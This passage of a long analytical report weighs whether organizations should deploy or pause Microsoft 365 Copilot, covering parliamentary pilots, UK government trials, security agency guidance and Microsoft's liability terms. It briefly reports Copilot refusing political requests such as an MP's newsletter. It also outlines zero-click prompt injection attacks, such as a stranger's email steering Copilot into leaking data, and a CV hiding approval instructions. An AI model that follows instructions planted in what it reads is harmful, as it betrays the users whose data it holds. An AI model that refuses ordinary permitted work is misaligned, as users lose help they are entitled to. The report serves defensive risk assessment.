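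The Parliament disabled certain features until it could finish assessing how much data providers received. Its support desk, quoted in Computing, explained that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks that the device could have done itself, and that until the assessment was complete, "it is considered safer to keep such features disabled". The Parliament did not cite prompt injection, which could also affect an assistant that runs entirely on a laptop.

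People at the Parliament kept using AI after the features were switched off. By July, about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, were using it every day, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Committee chairs complained that members and their assistants were using it to draft amendments, some of which cited nonexistent laws. The Parliament was by then testing its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, partly to stop people pasting draft laws into public chatbots.

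The hub runs on the Parliament's own systems and is meant for sensitive work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that commercial tools will remain available for less sensitive tasks. This is a rollout by data type, but it relies on each person to judge which files are sensitive. Because the Parliament runs the hub, it may also be able to control which outside addresses the assistant can contact, which Copilot's customers mostly can't do. The Parliament will need that control if the hub ever reads members' incoming mail.

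### The British Parliament and other organizations

The British Parliament trialled the full version of Copilot and discovered late in the process that old document-sharing links could give the assistant access to material it shouldn't show. Parliament paused the full rollout to check old permissions, particularly for information covered by parliamentary privilege. Davies (2026), the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, gives a first-hand account of the decision in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*.

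In April 2026 Parliament began a stage of "early adoption" instead of withdrawing Copilot altogether. It aims to have 1,000 active users by April 2027. During this stage, teams improve how they manage information while testing continues. The Norwegian university NTNU had held back in 2024 for a similar reason.

Other large employers have moved faster. Horton's *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (2025) reports that HMRC, Britain's tax authority, planned 32,000 licences in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, and made staff complete a 90-minute course before it turned on their licences. Every employee can meet that condition, but training can't help someone notice an attack that never appears on the screen. The University of Manchester's *Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout begins for Professional Services colleagues* (2026) describes a rollout by staff group after a first cohort of more than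 2,000. The consulting firm Accenture instead gave Copilot to everyone, according to The Next Web's *Accenture deploys Microsoft 365 Copilot to all 743,000 employees*.

GZERO Media reported in 2024 that the US departments of Energy, Veterans Affairs and Agriculture and the Social Security Administration had taken steps to ban generative AI tools.

No public source seems to link any of these bans, pauses or restrictions to EchoLeak, ReLeak or another zero-click disclosure. The organizations cited concerns about outside cloud services and old permissions. Some may have reacted to the disclosures privately, so we can't tell from the public cases whether zero-click attacks have changed anyone's decision.

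### What government pilots found

Three British government trials offer the best public evidence of what an organization gives up by refusing Copilot. The largest gave licences to 20,000 employees in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that participants estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. About 17 per cent noticed no clear saving, and 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without it.

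The 26-minute figure is a rough estimate. Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and each picked a range, such as "more than an hour", which the evaluators converted into a single figure. The evaluators also made no comparison with people who lacked Copilot. The reported adoption rate of about 80 per cent counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* compared survey responses from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 other employees. It found that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026). The trial focused on central office staff, so the result is limited evidence about people who deal with the public all day.

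The third trial, at the Department for Business and Trade, produced the least favourable result. Evaluators found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence that these had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. The department says about 70 per cent of the participants were volunteers, who were probably keener than the average employee.

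The trials mostly recorded how people felt about security. The Government Digital Service found that worries about sensitive data reduced the benefit for a minority. Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, say that uncertainty about security and acceptable use made people cautious. Most organizations in the large trial left Copilot's internet access off, which was the default, so the reported savings come largely from use without it. This is mildly encouraging for organizations that want to turn off web search.

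The trials were designed to measure usefulness, not resistance to attack. The Work and Pensions trial ran until March 2025, two months after Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak and before Microsoft first tried to fix it. By the end, staff were using a product with a zero-click flaw that Microsoft knew about and the department presumably did not. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked them, but a pilot can go smoothly even when the product has a serious flaw.

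### How many organizations have held back

Surveys suggest that many organizations have delayed copilots over security, but most of the figures come from companies that sell a remedy. *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* gives more detail from CoreView, whose survey on SharePoint fears appeared earlier. AvePoint's *The State of AI in 2026* covers generative AI in general, and a survey by the security company Apono, reported by SecurityBrief US, covers AI agents. Moore (2025) reports 2025 results from Gartner, a research firm that sells advice rather than security software.

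| Survey | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreView | Published July 2026 | 279 decision-makers, 86% of them in the US | 66% had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears about SharePoint data |
| AvePoint | 2026 | 750 IT leaders | 86.9% had delayed generative AI, by nearly six months on average |
| Apono | December 2025 | 250 senior security professionals | Most were slowing projects with AI agents |
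| Gartner | 2025 | 187 IT leaders | 40% were piloting Copilot and 19% planned to |

CoreView's figure combines delays with cancellations, so a company that spent six weeks correcting permissions counts the same as one that gave up on Copilot. Seventy-three per cent of top executives and vice presidents reported a delay or cancellation, compared with 60 per cent of managers. CoreView suggests that executives see the risks more clearly, but they may also know about decisions that managers don't.

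Gartner's figures show slow adoption, but not that security caused it. In 2024, 6 per cent of respondents had finished a pilot and were moving to a large deployment, according to Goss, Cain and Roth (2024), in *Copilot for Microsoft 365*. In 2025, only 5 per cent of organizations that had finished a pilot were moving to a larger deployment. Gartner analyst Dan Wilson blamed both the difficulty of proving a financial return and the work of reducing risk. He said some organizations limited Copilot to trusted users in low-risk roles. Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check* likewise found in early 2026 that most enterprises were still piloting Copilot.

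Caution seems to be common, often because of oversharing. The published results don't report prompt injection separately, so it is unknown how many organizations have held back because of it.

### The argument for a ban

The case for refusing a copilot because of zero-click attacks has three premises:

1. Vendors can't fix the underlying weakness.
2. The data within the copilot's reach is too valuable to risk.
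3. The benefit is modest.

The first premise is probably true for the foreseeable future, but it doesn't justify a ban by itself, because an attack can still fail at another step. The case for a ban requires a stronger premise, that attackers will keep finding complete routes despite the customer's controls. The record of the past two years makes that plausible but doesn't show how often it will happen.

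The second premise is true of only some people. A leak from a general counsel's mailbox could ruin a merger, while one from the mailbox of an employee who books meeting rooms would be embarrassing at worst. This is an argument for withholding the copilot from particular people.

The third premise matters more than the security debate suggests. If 1,000 employees each save 19 minutes a day, each saves about 70 hours over 220 working days. At £30 an hour, the total is worth £2.1 million a year before licence costs. If a leak would cost £20 million, a ban is worthwhile only if leaks would otherwise happen more than about once every ten years. But if only a fifth of the saved time becomes useful work, the benefit falls to about £420,000 a year, and a ban is worthwhile if leaks would otherwise happen more than about once every 48 years. The Department for Business and Trade's finding on productivity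 makes the lower figure plausible.

Opponents of a ban reply that controls reduce the loss. In the second case, controls that prevented 90 per cent of leaks without making the copilot less useful would raise the break-even leak rate, measured without controls, tenfold to about one every five years. This reply is strong where the controls work and employees can spare the features, but weaker where the controls hide the material an employee finds most useful.

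Nobody has reported a real theft, which counts against high estimates of the risk but can't rule out a rate of one leak per customer every 48 years. At that rate, 10,000 customers would have about 208 leaks a year. If only one in 1,000 became public, people would hear of a case roughly every five years, and Aim disclosed EchoLeak only 18 months ago.

Many organizations would struggle to stop using a copilot, although supporters of a pilot can argue that stopping later is always possible. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT professionals, only 12 per cent of respondents had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down an AI system. More than half did not know how long a halt would take during a security incident. Employees may also resist, since Wilson says they will fight to keep their licences. An organization that relies on being able to withdraw a copilot should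 practise doing so during the pilot.

Waiting makes sense when an organization expects to learn something from it, because a ban is easier to reverse than a leak. The House waited and got a service on terms it could accept. A cure for prompt injection may never come, so a pause over zero-click attacks needs achievable conditions. For example, a company could wait until Microsoft's external-email rule leaves preview and has passed the company's own weekly tests for three months.

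### What employees use instead

The most common objection to a ban is that employees will turn to unapproved tools. Legislatures offer examples. In February 2026 a member of the House of Commons called Copilot "the only AI that we are allowed to use", according to Hansard. Another MP told PoliticsHome that many colleagues used tools such as ChatGPT every day for letters and speeches. A US congressional aide exported years of text messages and contacts to a personal Claude account, and a former senior staffer described AI use in his office as "a free-for-all".

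These examples show demand for AI, but they don't show that bans cause unapproved use. Congressional staff were using their own accounts while about half of the House's Copilot licences went unused. This may be partly because Copilot declines political requests, which are central to their jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes its refusal to criticize parties or politicians, and Davies reports that it blocked a British MP from writing a newsletter.

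An unapproved public chatbot is safer against zero-click attacks than a copilot that reads the whole mailbox. A stranger's email can't reach the chatbot unless an employee pastes it in, and the chatbot can't search the rest of the mailbox. Employees can still disclose data themselves, for example by pasting in a draft contract, which gives it to another company, perhaps under terms that protect it poorly. The zero-click risk returns when employees connect their work mail to an outside assistant, which the organization's controls don't cover.

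An organization that bans its copilot should therefore block those connections and offer a replacement. Wilson mentions two cheaper alternatives to a full licence, Copilot Chat with enterprise data protection and Teams Premium for meeting summaries. Copilot Chat without access to company data would cover much of the drafting that people now do in public chatbots.

### One organization, three decisions

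A hypothetical manufacturer has ten lawyers, 60 salespeople and a public inbox that five employees answer. All the figures below are invented, and the benefits are net of licence costs.

The lawyers hold merger papers and advice on lawsuits. The company puts the chance of a leak at one in 200 a year and the cost at £5 million. The benefit is small because much of the lawyers' work depends on nuance. Thomas and Woolgar say legal staff may find Copilot less useful than others do. Excluding external email would cut the risk by 90 per cent, but it would also halve the benefit by hiding letters from courts and opposing lawyers.

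The sales team's data would do less harm if leaked, and the team does more routine writing. After correcting its permissions, the company estimates a one in 50 chance of a leak that would cost £500,000. Excluding external email would again remove 90 per cent of the risk, but also 60 per cent of the benefit, because salespeople mostly want help with customers' messages.

Anyone can write to the public inbox, and its staff have to read what arrives. Barring Copilot from reading external email would leave it with almost nothing to do there. Instead, the company can remove access to private data by setting up a separate assistant that sees only the inbox, published product information and standard replies. The company estimates a one in ten chance of a leak each year under either setup. A leak would cost £500,000 if the assistant had the employees' full access and £20,000 if it had only the inbox.

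| Team | Setup | Benefit per year | Expected loss per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Full Copilot | £4,000 | £25,000 | −£21,000 |
| Legal | Without external email | £2,000 | £2,500 | −£500 |
| Sales | Full Copilot, permissions corrected | £90,000 | £10,000 | £80,000 |
| Sales | The same, without external email | £36,000 | £1,000 | £35,000 |
| Public inbox | Full Copilot | £15,000 | £50,000 | −£35,000 |
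| Public inbox | Separate assistant | £12,000 | £2,000 | £10,000 |

For the legal department, the restricted setup falls just short of breaking even, so a slightly better product or a slightly lower risk would justify deploying it. The company should pause the rollout rather than ban it, state what it is waiting for, and give the lawyers Copilot Chat without company data in the meantime. It also has to keep legal advice out of other employees' copilots. For example, before lawyers email advice to sales, they can apply a label that blocks copilots from using it.

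Sales should get Copilot with external email included, starting with a pilot of perhaps ten people chosen at random, because volunteers would make the benefit look larger than it is. If the expected loss with full Copilot rose from £10,000 to more than £60,000, excluding external email would be better.

The public inbox should get the separate assistant, as long as it can't send anything by itself. The British Parliament built an agent for one MP's inbox that sorted messages, drafted standard replies and automatically forwarded constituents' cases to a caseworker. Parliament never put it into live use, because of its cost and complexity in Copilot Studio, and is rebuilding the functions with Microsoft's Power Automate. If the model chooses where to forward a case, a stranger's email might cause it to pick the stranger's address, so the company should fix the caseworker's address in the software,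 where the model can't change it.

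## What security agencies and analysts advise

In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised that language models may be a poor fit for some systems, because nobody can fully remove the risk of prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that many security specialists misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, which they already know how to fix.

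### Why programmers could fix SQL injection

SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a company website has a staff directory, and the site builds each database command by pasting whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM staff WHERE name = '…'`

A visitor who types Smith gets Smith's entry. But a visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a second condition, so the database runs this command:

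`SELECT * FROM staff WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 equals 1 for every employee, the visitor gets the whole directory.

Programmers prevent this with a parameterized query. They send the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and send the visitor's text separately. The database then looks for an employee whose name is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The visitor can't get around this by rewording the input, so the programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type.

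David C's matching example is a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The programmer can't use a placeholder to keep the CV separate from the recruiter's instruction, because the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. David C describes the usual defences, such as marking the CV as data or scanning it for instructions, as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one.

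The NCSC has held roughly this view for years. In August 2023, Martin R wrote in *Thinking about the security of AI systems* that no failsafe measure could remove the risk of prompt injection "at present". David C goes further and sees a good chance that developers will never fix it as thoroughly as SQL injection.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. David C warns that a similar wave may follow as companies build language models into most of their software. In a press statement reproduced in ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, the NCSC warns of breaches worse than those of the 2010s. The evidence from copilots doesn't yet support this stronger warning, since nobody has reported a theft using EchoLeak or ReLeak.

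### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. For example, a web server may be able to read every file on a machine, and a visitor without that access may ask it for the payroll file. The programmer can fix this by making the server check the visitor's permissions before opening a file.

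In EchoLeak, Copilot was the deputy, because it used the employee's access to follow an outsider's email. A permission check doesn't solve this, because the request comes from the employee's own session. Organizations therefore have to limit how likely the confusion is and how much damage it can do. David C groups the recommended measures under four headings:

- **Awareness:** Developers should learn about prompt injection, and the people who own the risk should know that no product removes it.
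- **Secure design:** Ordinary software, rather than the model, should limit what the system can do.
- **Making attacks harder:** Developers can mark outside text as data, but they shouldn't rely on blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.
- **Monitoring:** Operators should log enough to notice suspicious activity, such as failed attempts to use a tool while an attacker refines an attack.

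The advice on monitoring suits a company that runs its own assistant. A Copilot customer sees less of what the assistant does, and an attacker can refine the malicious email on another system before sending it.

David C believes that design matters most, and that designers should assume an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, then work out the worst that could happen. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

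Under this rule, if Copilot retrieved a stranger's email to answer a finance director's question, it would lose access to the company's files while the email was in its input. If the email came from a supplier who could open 40 files on a shared project site, Copilot could use only those 40. If the input included text from several people, Copilot could use only what all of them were allowed to open.

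The rule would be very restrictive if it also applied to colleagues. A chief executive's Copilot couldn't compare a junior employee's email with a board paper, because the junior employee isn't allowed to read the paper. David C's example concerns only "random external people", for whom the restriction would be less disruptive. Either version would have stopped EchoLeak, but only Microsoft could build it into Copilot. Customers can come closest with the external-email rule, which keeps the stranger's message out of Copilot instead of limiting the data Copilot can access.

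### The test applied to a public inbox

David C concludes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". A public inbox is a hard case for this advice because anyone can write to it. A company can apply the worst-case test by imagining that the most malicious person who might send an email has the assistant's access.

A full copilot fails this test, since few companies would let that person search their employees' mail and files. The hypothetical manufacturer's separate assistant does better because it can access only the inbox and standard material. The attacker could still read other people's enquiries, but the manufacturer could probably accept that if most of them were about spare parts. A clinic whose patients describe their symptoms could not accept it, nor could a whistleblowing service, where a sender's name might be enough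 to put someone in danger.

The clinic could narrow the task further by having a program give the model one message at a time, without access to any others, and accept only an answer from a fixed list, such as "appointment", "prescription" or "other". A malicious email could then do little more than end up in the wrong category. But the model couldn't use a patient's earlier messages to draft a reply, so the clinic would lose much of what a copilot offers. If misfiling a message could be dangerous, because a patient might be describing a heart attack, a person should read the inbox instead.

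The test is therefore better at rejecting particular setups than whole tasks. David C also doesn't say how much risk is tolerable, which leaves the hardest decision to the organization. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* says the only way to avoid prompt injection is to give up language models, and that this is no longer really possible. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but a clinic can still decide not to use a language model for its patients' mail.

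### Joint guidance from six agencies

Six agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data.

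The agencies define agents as systems that plan and act towards a goal without continuous human involvement. Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks on its own, fits this definition. Copilot answering a question about a contract is closer to what the agencies call generative AI, which produces content for people to use. But the three ReLeak attacks all began with a routine question, and Copilot's search, file creation and code tools carried out the remaining steps. The agencies' guidance is therefore relevant even to customers whose copilot seems to be only a chatbot.

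Taken literally, the advice would rule out an agent for lawyers, executives and almost anyone else with confidential mail. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes the advice as aimed mainly at important systems in government and critical infrastructure, though the agencies also address industry. A private company might reasonably accept more risk for its sales team, but would need a good reason to do so for its merger files.

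The agencies' advice on design is mainly for developers, though they suggest that vendors and operators consult it when choosing a product. Their advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators (including the customer). In it, they recommend starting with little access and autonomy, expanding both in stages, and preparing to withdraw them if something goes wrong. They also recommend human approval where a mistake would be serious, such as when data leaves the network.

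Some of the agencies' advice to operators assumes that operators control the software. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and to make agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. A Copilot customer depends on Microsoft for both measures.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published advice for organizations adopting agents. In the version that New Business reprinted, the NCSC recommends starting with tightly limited pilots and says an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes it as saying that organizations should "plan for failure".

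Copilot would have failed a strict version of that test while the ReLeak flaws were open, because customers could neither see nor block requests sent from Microsoft's cloud. Much other cloud software would fail too. The test is more useful for individual functions. For example, a company can contain an agent that drafts replies for an employee to send, but has much less control over one that sends them itself.

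In August 2026 the NCSC followed this with interim advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice calls for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) adds that it covers the ability to stop an agent quickly and that more formal guidance will follow. A quick stop would limit the damage from an attacker who keeps asking questions, as in ChatMate, but would help less against an attack such as EchoLeak, which took the data in a single answer.

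### The European standard and its sources

David C's four headings follow TS 104 223, a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI. ETSI adopted the specification's successor, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, the day the NCSC published his paper. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) separates "Developers", who create or adapt an AI system, from "System Operators", who deploy one in their own organization. A company that buys Copilot is a System Operator, and Microsoft is the Developer.

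Under the standard, such a customer should grant the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, test it before deployment, log what the system and its users do, and prepare a plan for incidents. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The customer can choose controls based on their cost and its own tolerance for risk, but ETSI warns that AI systems will remain riskier than usual even with controls.

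Other provisions are harder for a customer to follow. ETSI requires both operators and developers to ensure that a system's design can withstand attacks, but a Copilot customer had no part in the design. The customer can ask the vendor for evidence, and ETSI tells operators to check whether outside suppliers follow the standard.

The ETSI provision most relevant to prompt injection covers threats that developers can't resolve. Developers have to tell operators about these threats, and operators have to tell their users. The message should explain the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. This clearly applies to the model's general vulnerability to injected instructions. It is less clear whether the provision would have required Microsoft to warn customers about the ReLeak flaws while fixing them, because Microsoft could resolve those flaws and eventually did. ETSI names indirect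 prompt injection in its introduction but not in any of the provisions.

ETSI also cites a 2023 guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell*, in its principles on design, human oversight, protecting assets and monitoring. It cites two documents from the US standards agency NIST: the *AI Risk Management Framework* in its principle on awareness of threats, and a catalogue of attacks on machine learning in its principle on assessing them. All of these principles apply to both developers and operators, so ETSI treats the documents as useful to customers too. They do not replace the settings and tests that a particular copilot needs.

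OWASP, a non-profit group best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, writes more for developers. According to David C, it ranks prompt injection first among the attacks to consider when "developing and securing" applications that use language models. Customers can't fix such weaknesses in Microsoft's software, but they can use the list to question a vendor. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for assessing threats but warn that its 2025 list may miss some threats specific to AI agents. Their reading list includes OWASP's 2026 list for agents.

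### What Gartner's advice to block AI browsers means for copilots

Gartner gave much blunter advice in December 2025. Moore quotes it as telling security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner advised companies to block them until they can manage the risks adequately. That condition is so vague that a company would struggle to know when to end the pause.

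Gartner's advice covers web browsers that can automate transactions on websites and have a built-in AI sidebar that can summarize and work with the page in an open tab. It doesn't cover Copilot in Word, Outlook or Teams, which are not browsers. Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser is closer to Gartner's description, since it can work with the active tab. A company that follows the advice should therefore decide on Edge's AI features separately from the rest of Copilot.

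The risks in Infosecurity Magazine's account are scenarios rather than counts of incidents. They include indirect prompt injection, a browser that gives away a password on a fake site, an agent that mistakenly makes an expensive purchase, and an employee who gets the browser to complete security training. Gartner also objects that default settings put convenience ahead of security. The reasoning applies partly to copilots, which are also exposed to indirect prompt injection. But a browser agent reads whatever site it visits and may be logged in to a bank or a shop, while a copilot's main danger is the amount of company data it can search.

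Gartner's Cain and Hare (2025), in *AI Solution Report*, told clients in November to understand Copilot's strengths and weaknesses and mitigate its risks. Gartner's warning to block browsers came three weeks later. The advice differs, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks because different analysts wrote for different readers.

In a talk in Sydney, Gartner analyst Dennis Xu described Copilot's five main security risks, which a summary on daily.dev lists as overshared documents, malicious prompts that run code, data exposed through outside apps, prompt injection and offensive output. Xu recommended restricting Copilot's access to email and outside apps, monitoring how employees use it, turning on Microsoft's content filters and training people to check its answers. Limiting email access is the most useful of these measures against an attack like EchoLeak, but checking answers doesn't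 help once the browser has loaded the image.

Xu also joked that companies should ban Copilot on Friday afternoons. According to Windows Central's *Should tired workers be banned from using Microsoft Copilot on Friday afternoons?*, the joke was about tired employees who fail to notice offensive output, not about data leaks.

Older analyst advice can be misleading now. Gartner's *Go Beyond Baseline Microsoft 365 GenAI Controls to Secure Copilot* (February 2024) recommended adding third-party safeguards to Copilot or considering alternative products. Third-party tools can help find overshared files, one of Gartner's main concerns, but they don't appear able to screen what Copilot retrieves before the model reads it.

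Analysts sell advice, and Gartner sells it to both buyers and vendors. In August 2025, two months after Aim disclosed EchoLeak, Ryan and Roth (2025) urged Microsoft's partners in *Security and Governance* to help customers with Copilot's governance problems "or risk losing the opportunity". Forrester uses the six agencies' guidance to present AEGIS, its own security framework. Security vendors reuse the analysts' warnings. For example, PointGuard AI's *Gartner Warns Organizations to Block AI Browsers* repeats Gartner's warning, then recommends adopting AI security platforms.

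The advice can still be right despite these interests. Gartner's warning about email access, for example, matches what the published attacks showed. But Gartner sells the full reports, so most readers see only a summary or a news story and should check each recommendation against the attacks they are worried about.

### Common ground, disagreements and what a customer can do

The agencies and ETSI agree that some risk will remain, that an assistant should have as little access as possible, and that someone should monitor it and prepare for failure. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of organizations suggests, because the same few experts may account for much of it. The NCSC helped write the joint guidance, David C's paper follows ETSI's specification, and ETSI cites earlier NCSC guidelines. The published attacks on Copilot are better evidence for the advice, because limiting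 access to data or keeping out strangers' email would have reduced or prevented the losses.

The sharpest disagreement is over sensitive data. The six agencies would keep agents away from it, while ETSI lets each operator weigh the cost of controls against its tolerance for risk. A law firm that followed the agencies might decide not to use an agent at all, while one that followed ETSI could deploy it with restrictions and record its reasons. David C's worst-case test can help a firm choose between these approaches, because the firm has to describe the possible loss before accepting the risk.

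The six agencies recommend filters for prompt injection as a partial protection. David C accepts that some of these products reduce the risk, but would put more effort into limits that still hold when the model follows the attacker's instructions. The tests of adaptive attacks support David C's priorities.

| Advice | How far a Copilot customer can follow it |
|---|---|
| Give the assistant as little access as possible | Largely, by correcting permissions and blocking sensitive sites, but employees' own mail is harder to restrict |
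| Keep strangers' text away from private data | Partly, with the external-email rule, which misses forwarded messages and guests' files |
| Require approval before data leaves | Partly, for drafts and some agents, but not for images or requests from Microsoft's servers |
| Monitor what the assistant does | Partly, through Microsoft's audit log |
| Test before deployment | Yes, with harmless messages and invented projects, repeated after deployment |
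| Start small and prepare to stop | Yes, if someone has the authority to stop it and has practised doing so |
| Build the assistant so that its access drops when it reads a stranger's text | No, only Microsoft can do this |

Customers can turn the advice they can't carry out themselves into questions for the vendor. Before signing or renewing a contract, a customer can ask whether the copilot ever combines text from strangers with private data, which routes out of the service the vendor blocks regardless of what the model does, and when the vendor tells customers about flaws it hasn't fixed. Large customers are more likely than small ones to get full answers, but a refusal to answer can also help a company decide whose mailboxes the copilot may read.

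## How residual risk is divided between vendor and customer

When a copilot leaks data despite every available control, Microsoft's standard terms leave most of the loss with the customer. Microsoft repairs the flaw but caps its liability at about a year's subscription fees, and the customer has to answer to regulators, clients and employees. This division is easiest to defend when the customer could have prevented the loss, but in a zero-click attack the customer controls only some of the steps.

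### Who secures what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under a model called shared responsibility. A customer that rents a bare server secures the software it installs, and the provider secures the building and the hardware. A customer that rents a finished program has less to secure, because the provider also runs the program.

Microsoft's shared responsibility model divides AI into three layers. The platform is the language model and the computers that run it. The application builds the prompt, adds company data and connects plugins. The usage layer covers who has the assistant, what data they can reach and how they behave. With a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft runs the first two layers. A Microsoft e-book lists the customer's responsibilities as user training, identity and access, and data security and governance.

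EchoLeak crossed all three layers.

| Step in EchoLeak | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Copilot retrieved a stranger's email | Microsoft, and since June 2026 customers who use the external-email rule |
| The classifier let the instructions through | Microsoft |
| The model followed the instructions | Microsoft and the company that trained the model |
| The model's input contained confidential data | The customer, but sometimes only by hiding files the employee needs |
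| The browser sent the data out through Teams | Microsoft |

If the company left payroll files open to everyone, it failed to do its part under the shared responsibility model. But if the attacker took a merger plan from the finance director's Copilot, the company may have done its part in full, since the director was supposed to have the plan. In that case, Microsoft's filter failed, and the attacker used access that the customer had properly granted. The shared responsibility model assigns security work but not the cost of such a loss, so the customer has to check the contract to see who pays.

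### What Microsoft pays, and what it excludes

The Microsoft Customer Agreement is a standard contract that many organizations accept as written, though large ones can negotiate. In a copy from August 2023, Microsoft (2023) limits its liability for a subscription to the fees the customer paid for that product in the 12 months before the incident. It pays only direct damages, not indirect losses such as lost profits or lost business information. The agreement lifts the cap for most breaches of confidentiality, but not for those involving customer data, which is what a copilot would leak.

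The hypothetical manufacturer put the cost of a leak from its lawyers at £5 million. If it pays £300 a year for each of 75 Copilot licences, its annual fees are £22,500. Even if it proved that Microsoft had broken the contract, it could recover at most that amount, or 0.45 per cent of its loss. If a court also counted the fees for the rest of Microsoft 365, at another £500 a person, the limit would be £60,000, or 1.2 per cent. Much of the £5 million would probably be lost business, which the agreement excludes anyway.

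Switching vendors is unlikely to help much, because Google's standard Workspace agreement and Salesforce's main services agreement have also long capped most liability at about a year's fees.

Microsoft also promises to defend customers against lawsuits, but only those alleging that its product infringes a patent, copyright or similar right, or misappropriates a trade secret. If a customer's client sues because Copilot sent a contract to a criminal, that promise probably doesn't apply. The customer has to defend Microsoft against claims that the customer's use of a product harmed a third party. If the client sued Microsoft too, Microsoft might try to make the customer defend it under that term.

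Microsoft goes further for copyright. *For Online Services*, the terms that apply across its cloud products, extends the promise to text and images that its AI produces, provided the customer hasn't disabled the safety systems. Microsoft may therefore provide a lawyer for a company sued because Copilot reproduced a journalist's article, but a company sued because Copilot leaked a client's file pays for its own. Microsoft may find copyright claims easier to predict, since the harm from a leak depends on what the customer stored.

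The same terms are much harsher for dangerous uses. If a failure of the service could cause death or serious injury, the customer uses it at its own risk and must cover Microsoft's costs from any resulting claim, without a cap, even a claim that Microsoft was negligent. A whistleblowing service whose copilot exposed a source could fall into this category, which is another reason to keep copilots away from whistleblowing inboxes.

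The 2023 agreement gives no warranty for preview features, and the external-email rule is still in preview. A customer should still use the rule, but may have no contractual remedy if it stops working.

Customers are also limited in what they can test, because Microsoft forbids them to reverse-engineer its services or to gain unauthorized access by evading the standing instructions it gives its models. Asking Copilot about an invented project mentioned in a test email shouldn't break these rules, but writing a realistic attack to see whether it gets past the classifier might. A company should get permission before running that kind of test or work within Microsoft's bug-bounty rules.

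Bug-bounty rules also influence which weaknesses researchers report to vendors. Google's reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, covers hidden instructions that make an assistant send someone's data to an attacker, but not those that only make it write something wrong. This is a reasonable way to rank reports, but it gives researchers little reason to report a working prompt injection until they also find a way to send data out.

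A customer has to check which version of the terms it agreed to, because Microsoft changes them often. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records revisions in May, July, August and November to the clause on responsible use of AI. Some changes favour customers. Since June, Microsoft has accepted the same capped liability for web queries from Copilot Studio agents as for other customer data, according to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. PPC Land (2026) reports a less favourable change in May, when Microsoft cut its notice period for new AI subcontractors with access to customer data from six months to 30 days.

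### "No action for users of this service to take"

Microsoft (2022) points out that when it fixes a flaw on its own servers, it protects every customer at once. Nobody stays exposed because an administrator forgot to install an update. This is an advantage over older software, but customers may know very little about the period before the fix.

Customers used to know even less about flaws in cloud services. TechTarget's *Tenable slams Microsoft over Azure vulnerabilities* covers a 2022 complaint by the security company Tenable that Microsoft had silently patched one of two serious Azure flaws Tenable had reported. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes giving cloud flaws public CVE numbers.

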